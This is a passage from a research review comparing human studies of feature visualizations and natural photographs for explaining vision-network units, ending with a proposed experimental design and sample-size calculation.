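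Descriptions of EnergyDPS's images also agreed with each other slightly more than descriptions of the other methods' images did, but nobody checked whether the descriptions were correct. If a generator often turned a certain curve into a heart, people would agree that they saw a heart even if the unit responded only to the curve. The paper shows the four most activating photographs beside some of its visualizations, but the raters did not score any photographs. It argues against photographs partly because finding them took 4,252 seconds per direction, compared with 96 for an EnergyDPS image. However, a single pass through the dataset can find the most activating photographs for every direction in a layer, so the time per direction should be far lower when studying thousands of directions.

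None of these studies asked people to predict a unit's activation. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to an objective test. It gave a network 12 faults and measured how well synthesized images helped people discover them. One fault made the network label many photographs containing a fork as cicadas. Because the correct answers were known, a picture that looked convincing but misled people would have scored badly. Of the seven existing methods tested, the best on average adjusts an image generator's internal activations to make small patches that cause the mistake when added to a photograph.

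This result is encouraging for generators, since their pictures evidently conveyed something true about the network. But the researchers had planted the faults, which were strong associations that affected output categories and mostly involved easily recognized objects or textures. An ordinary unit in the middle of a network may respond to something much harder to draw or name. The experiment also put natural exemplars at a disadvantage, because a dataset reveals a fault only if it contains photographs that trigger it.

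*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies feature visualization to a diffusion model itself. The method generates an image with the model while amplifying the chosen feature, then optimizes from that image. The paper shows the results beside dataset examples and evaluates them qualitatively, on the grounds that researchers still have no accepted measure of human interpretability. Nguyen and colleagues could reasonably take that position in 2016, but it is harder to defend now because the activation-prediction task has been in use since 2020.

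## What the human tests compared and what a fair test needs

Researchers have tested most of the newer methods on people, but the tests differ in nearly everything that affects a score. The table lists the experiments in which participants saw visualizations of individual units. A hidden unit is one inside the network rather than at its output.

| Method | Year | People | Units | Task | Natural exemplars as a condition | No-reference control | Result |
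|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 method | 2020 | 10 | 45 hidden | Activation prediction | Yes | Yes | Photographs 92%, visualizations 82% |
| 2017 method | 2020 | 23 | 80 hidden | Activation prediction | Yes | No | Photographs 91%, visualizations 72% (largest display) |
| 2017 method | 2021 | 260 | 9 hidden | Activation prediction | Yes | No | Photographs 84%, visualizations 65% |
| 2017 method, alone and in a mixed display | 2021 | 250 | 18 hidden | Occlusion | Yes | Yes | 66–67% with any references, 60% without |
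| 2017 method | 2023 | 1,008 | 84 hidden in each network | Activation prediction | Yes | No | Photographs ahead in all seven networks compared |
| MACO | 2023 | 174 | 19 output categories, three networks | Occlusion | No | Yes | MACO ahead of the 2017 method and of no references |
| DiffExplainer | 2024 | 100 | Units shown by highlighted photographs | Rating resemblance | No | No | 3.08 out of 5, older method 2.40 |
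| Feature accentuation | 2024 | 293 | 50 hidden | Activation prediction, matched queries | One photograph | Yes | Accentuated image 58.4%, photograph 55.9%, none 50.3% |
| VITAL | 2025 | 58 | Output and hidden | Rating and describing | No | No | VITAL ahead of older methods |
| VITAL | 2025 | 42 | 4 output, 9 hidden | Occlusion | No | No | Hidden units: VITAL 95%, MACO 89% |
| DEXTER | 2025 | 100 | Units shown by highlighted photographs | Naming what images share | No | No | "None" less often than for DiffExplainer |
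| EnergyDPS | 2026 | 4 | 100 hidden | Describing and rating clarity | No | No | Highest average from all four people |

The 2023 total of 1,008 counts 63 people for each combination of network and reference type. The table has no rows for the averaged starting images of 2016, the image generator of the same year or the diversity term, because no published study appears to have tested people with and without these methods.

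### New methods have mostly competed with old ones

Six of the twelve experiments compared natural exemplars with visualizations. Five of those six used visualizations from the 2017 method. Photographs did better in four of these and tied in the fifth, which used the occlusion task. In the sixth experiment, from *Feature Accentuation*, the computed image did slightly better than a single photograph that looked unlike the image to be explained.

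Human studies have tested MACO, VITAL and the methods based on image generators only against other visualizations. Even the rating studies that included photographs used them only as the standard for judging the visualizations.

The experiments also tested different units. Those that compared visualizations with photographs used only hidden units, while the MACO experiment used only output units. There is no evidence on how any newer method compares with a full set of photographs for hidden units in a recent network.

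Only three experiments included both natural exemplars and a no-reference control. A fair test needs both, because the control shows how many answers people can get from the query images alone, and the exemplars show whether a visualization is worth computing.

### Why the percentages don't form a ranking

The percentages from these tests cannot be ranked directly because the questions were not equally hard. VITAL's 95% on hidden units is higher than the 92% that people scored with photographs in 2020, but this does not mean that VITAL works better than photographs. Feature accentuation's 58.4% is the lowest score, but it is not necessarily the worst result.

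A simple model makes the problem clear. Suppose people answer a share $b$ of the questions correctly without references, and the references settle the answer for a share $k$ of the questions. On the rest, people do as well as they would have done without references. Their score is then

$$s = b + (1-b)k.$$

If references settle half the questions, $k = 0.5$. People who would only guess without references then score 75% with them. People who would get 60% right without references, as in the 2021 occlusion experiment, score 80%, and people who would get 83% right, as in the pilot study for MACO, score about 92%. These scores differ even though the references are equally informative in each case.

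Solving for $k$ doesn't make the tasks comparable either. The model assumes that references either give a participant the answer or don't help at all, but some questions in the occlusion task are nearly impossible even for someone who understands the unit perfectly. The VITAL studies also didn't measure $b$.

Correcting for $b$ can be difficult even when the task and the type of reference stay the same. In 2023, people who saw photographs scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on ViT-B/32. Colin and colleagues subtracted the 60.0% and 53.6% that people had scored in their test of answering by elimination. This left gains of 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32, so they concluded that the order reverses. But the formula above gives $k \approx 0.57$ for both, which puts the two models level.

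Comparisons within one experiment avoid most of these problems. If two groups answer the same questions about the same units and differ only in the references they see, the difference between their scores is easy to interpret, at least for questions of that difficulty.

### How well photographs work on newer networks

The 2020 result might have applied only to InceptionV1, a network from 2014. Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in 2023 with networks ranging from InceptionV1 (6.8 million parameters) to ConvNeXt-B (89 million). Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million captioned images.

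People scored about 80% with photographs on all nine networks. On their project page, Zimmermann and colleagues call InceptionV1 more interpretable than the eight newer networks, but most differences between pairs of networks were not statistically significant. A safer conclusion is that ten years of progress in image recognition made hidden units no easier and not much harder to understand from photographs.

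Visualizations did worse than photographs in all seven networks for which the researchers had visualizations. The paper shows these scores in a chart but doesn't give the values. The network trained to resist adversarial examples had significantly higher scores with visualizations than every other network except InceptionV1. Scores with visualizations seemed to be lower for networks that classified images more accurately, while scores with photographs showed no such trend.

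This comparison was reasonably fair to the 2017 method. Zimmermann and colleagues found that settings tuned for InceptionV1 did not suit other networks, so they chose the number of steps and the weight of the diversity term separately for each unit. For the diversity term, they searched for the largest weight at which the images still activated the unit at least as strongly as any photograph did. However, a smaller weight might have produced images that people understood better.

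When participants saw photographs, their confident answers were correct more often than their hesitant ones for almost every network, but with visualizations this was true for at most two networks. Someone looking at visualizations therefore gets little warning when they have misunderstood the unit, which is a serious drawback for a researcher who has no correct answers to check against.

The units that people found easy with photographs were not consistently the ones they found easy with visualizations. Scores for the two types of reference were moderately correlated in a few networks, with no general pattern. Chance accounts for some of the mismatch, because each unit had only 30 answers per type of reference, but visualizations may help with some of the units that people find hard with photographs.

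The 80% also depends on easy questions, in which the query images came from the two ends of the activation ranking. Accuracy with photographs, which dropped sharply at the 99th percentile, generally kept falling at the 95th and 85th. A unit that was easy at the extremes did not reliably stay easy. (Through an oversight, only 63 of the 80 units were the same at every level of difficulty, but restricting the analysis to those gave the same picture.)

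The harder questions would be unfair if photographs at the 95th percentile activated a unit for a different reason than those at the very top. The researchers checked 15 units and found that activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak for the strongest images. This makes the problem less likely, though a unit that responds to both cats and cars could still have a smooth distribution.

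### What participants see in studies from 2026

In the clicking experiment, Colin and colleagues always showed the visualization, photographs and heatmaps together. Two of their six vision transformers learned from labelled categories. The other four are foundation models, which developers train on very large collections of images and adapt to many tasks. This table gives the median clicking score (50 corresponds to a spot with average activation), how similar different people's descriptions of the same unit were, and their average confidence from 1 to 5.

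| Network | Learned from | Clicking score | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labelled categories | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | Labelled categories | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Captions | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

Every foundation model scored below ViT-B, which is about the same size. People were most confident about DINOv2, even though it had the lowest clicking score and the lowest agreement. The differences in confidence are small, but they are a reason to be cautious about studies that ask people only how clear a picture looks, as the EnergyDPS study mostly did.

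The clicking score also depends on the method. When the researchers scored the same clicks against a different kind of heatmap, every network's score fell by 6 to 14 points. The two networks trained on labels no longer held a clear lead. ViT-B still scored highest, but DINOv3 and CLIP overtook the other, smaller network.

Clicking scores were higher for networks whose units respond to small, well-defined areas of an image, with a correlation of 0.91 across the six networks. The kind of unit may therefore matter as much as the kind of picture, which is another reason to compare pictures on the same units.

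Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, showed people no synthetic images at all. Their units were two directions that a sparse autoencoder had found in a network processing photographs of birds. One responds to branches and the other to water. The test had two parts:

1. Participants saw five strongly activating photographs, each divided into a grid of 16 squares. A score of 0, 1 or 2 on each square showed how strongly the unit responded there. Participants described what the unit responds to.
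2. They then saw ten new photographs, five strongly activating and five random, and predicted the score of every square.

The measure of success was the correlation between predicted and true scores, where 1 is perfect. This correlation averaged 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water. Gemma, a language model that worked from written captions of the squares, reached 0.66 for branches and 0.88 for water.

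Most participants named the right concept, but they had more trouble predicting the scores. A person can evidently know that a unit responds to water without knowing how strongly it responds to a particular patch of water. Prediction is therefore a harder test than description, and a better one for a method that is supposed to show details.

The study is too small to establish how well photographs work in general. It covered two units, both among the most active, and kept 16 of its 21 participants. Chiaburu and colleagues excluded people whose descriptions of both units were missing or very vague. Some of them may have tried and failed to understand the units, in which case excluding them made the photographs look more helpful than they were.

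Other recent experiments on hidden units also used photographs. In *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024), 48 people saw six photograph crops that strongly activate a unit, then had to pick out another such crop and one that suppresses the unit. In *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026), participants saw a group of 24 images from one end of a channel's activation ranking and chose which of two other groups matched it. Colin and colleagues used photographs too in their 2024 comparison of neurons with directions.

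All five of these studies showed natural exemplars, and only one added a visualization. Although the studies are not a systematic survey, researchers now seem to use photographs by default when they test how understandable a network is, while those who introduce a new visualization still rarely compare it with photographs.

### Designing the missing comparison

A fair test needs five groups of reference images for each unit:

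| Photographs | Visualizations | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | The baseline |
| 0 | 9 | Can visualizations replace photographs? |
| 9 | 9 | Do visualizations add anything to photographs? |
| 18 | 0 | Would nine more photographs add as much? |
| 0 | 0 | How far do the query images alone lead? |

The 18 photographs serve as a control, because any nine extra images might help. Some methods produce only one good picture per unit. That picture should be compared with a single photograph, to keep the numbers equal, and also with a set of nine, because a researcher can nearly always find nine photographs.

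People who develop a visualization method spend a lot of time on its settings, but the photographs it is compared with are usually just the nine with the highest activations. Those nine may be near-duplicates, or may show only one of several things the unit responds to. A careful experimenter would choose from different clusters of strongly activating photographs and crop each one around the area where the unit responds. If the visualization has a transparency mask, the photographs should have heatmaps. If it explains the unit's response to one photograph, as feature accentuation does, the comparison photographs should resemble that one. Experimenters should make these choices, for both the visualizations and the photographs, using units that they then leave out of the main test.

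A fair test should use hidden units drawn at random. The experimenters should fix the list before they see any pictures and keep units with confusing visualizations. Zimmermann and colleagues drew a layer at random and then a unit within it, because convolutional networks have more units in later layers. Colin and colleagues instead chose the three units that mattered most to a network's decision on each of 559 images, which is sensible for studying decisions but doesn't represent all units equally.

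The test questions must be hard enough to keep scores with photographs well below 100%, but not so hard that people with visualizations can only guess. A pilot study could find a difficulty at which people score about 75% with photographs. Both query images should resemble the reference images about equally, as in the matched questions of *Feature Accentuation*, so that people can't simply pick the more similar one. In a related check in 2021, Zimmermann and colleagues found that few reference photographs belonged to the same ImageNet category as the query.

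The display should leave out weakly activating references, because people can use them to answer by elimination. Each unit also needs several pairs of query images. The 2023 test used ten pairs per unit, and three people answered each pair.

**Analysing the answers.** The analysis has to treat both people and units as samples from larger populations. One suitable model for the probability $P$ that person $i$ answers correctly about unit $j$ in condition $c$ is

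$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_c + a_i + b_j + d_{jc}.$$

$\beta_c$ is the average effect of the condition, $a_i$ is the person's skill and $b_j$ is how easy the unit is. The last term, $d_{jc}$, allows a condition to help more with some units than others. Leaving it out makes the result look more certain than it is, as probably happened with the p-value for feature accentuation.

### How many units and answers

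Visualizations probably add only a little to a good set of photographs, so the test should be able to detect a small difference. Suppose that people would score 73% with photographs and 78% with photographs and visualizations. For 80% power, meaning that the experiment would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five, the usual formula gives

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.78 \times 0.22 + 0.73 \times 0.27)}{(0.78 - 0.73)^2} \approx 1{,}160$$

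answers per condition. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power.

This assumes that all the answers are independent, but answers about the same unit are correlated. If a unit is easy, most people will get it right, so a twentieth answer about it provides less information than an answer about a new unit. With $m$ answers per unit and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the required number of answers grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. For 20 answers per unit and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so the test needs about 3,350 answers per condition, spread over 168 units.

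A correlation of 0.1 is realistic. In the pilot study for the 2023 experiment, scores had a standard deviation of 0.15 between units. At an average score of about 75%, that corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.12, or somewhat less after allowing for chance variation in each unit's score.

| Answers per unit | Units | Answers per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 325 | 1,620 |
| 10 | 220 | 2,200 |
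| 20 | 168 | 3,350 |
| 50 | 137 | 6,830 |

More answers per unit can't make up for too few units. Even with unlimited answers, this design would need about 116 units. Colin and colleagues reached the same conclusion from a pilot study of 80 units in DINOv2. They repeatedly drew smaller samples from their data and measured how much the average score varied. The standard deviation was 0.014 with 30 fully tested units, compared with 0.028 with all 80 units and three answers about one image per unit. With 60 units it was 0.006, but this is too low for a whole network because the 60 came from the same 80 that supplied the reference score. For 60 units drawn from thousands, the standard deviation would be about 0.013, based on the published figures.

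Showing each unit in both conditions can reduce these numbers, because differences in difficulty between units largely cancel out. The size of the reduction depends on how closely the units' true scores in the two conditions are correlated. With 20 answers per unit in each condition, a correlation of 0.5 would reduce the requirement from 168 units to about 110, and 0.8 would reduce it to about 75. Different people should answer in the two conditions, because anyone who saw a unit in both would remember it.

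The reduction in units needed is likely to be modest when visualizations replace photographs, because the 2023 scores for the two were only weakly correlated. When visualizations are added to photographs, both groups see the same nine photographs, so their scores should be strongly correlated. This second comparison, which matters most to a researcher who already has good exemplars, may therefore need the fewest units.

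Answers from the same person are correlated too, which the calculation ignores. Giving each participant every condition, on different units, would remove much of that problem. A pilot study before the main experiment would provide better estimates of both correlations.

A test of this size is affordable, at roughly $3,000 for all five conditions. Each condition needs 3,360 answers, which 84 people could supply by answering 40 questions each. The estimate assumes a price per answer similar to that of the 2023 experiment, which produced 76,000 usable answers for about $12,000, including fees and payments for answers the researchers discarded.

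With 168 units, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 3.5 points on either side of the measured difference, so even a difference near zero would be useful because it would rule out a five-point benefit from adding visualizations.
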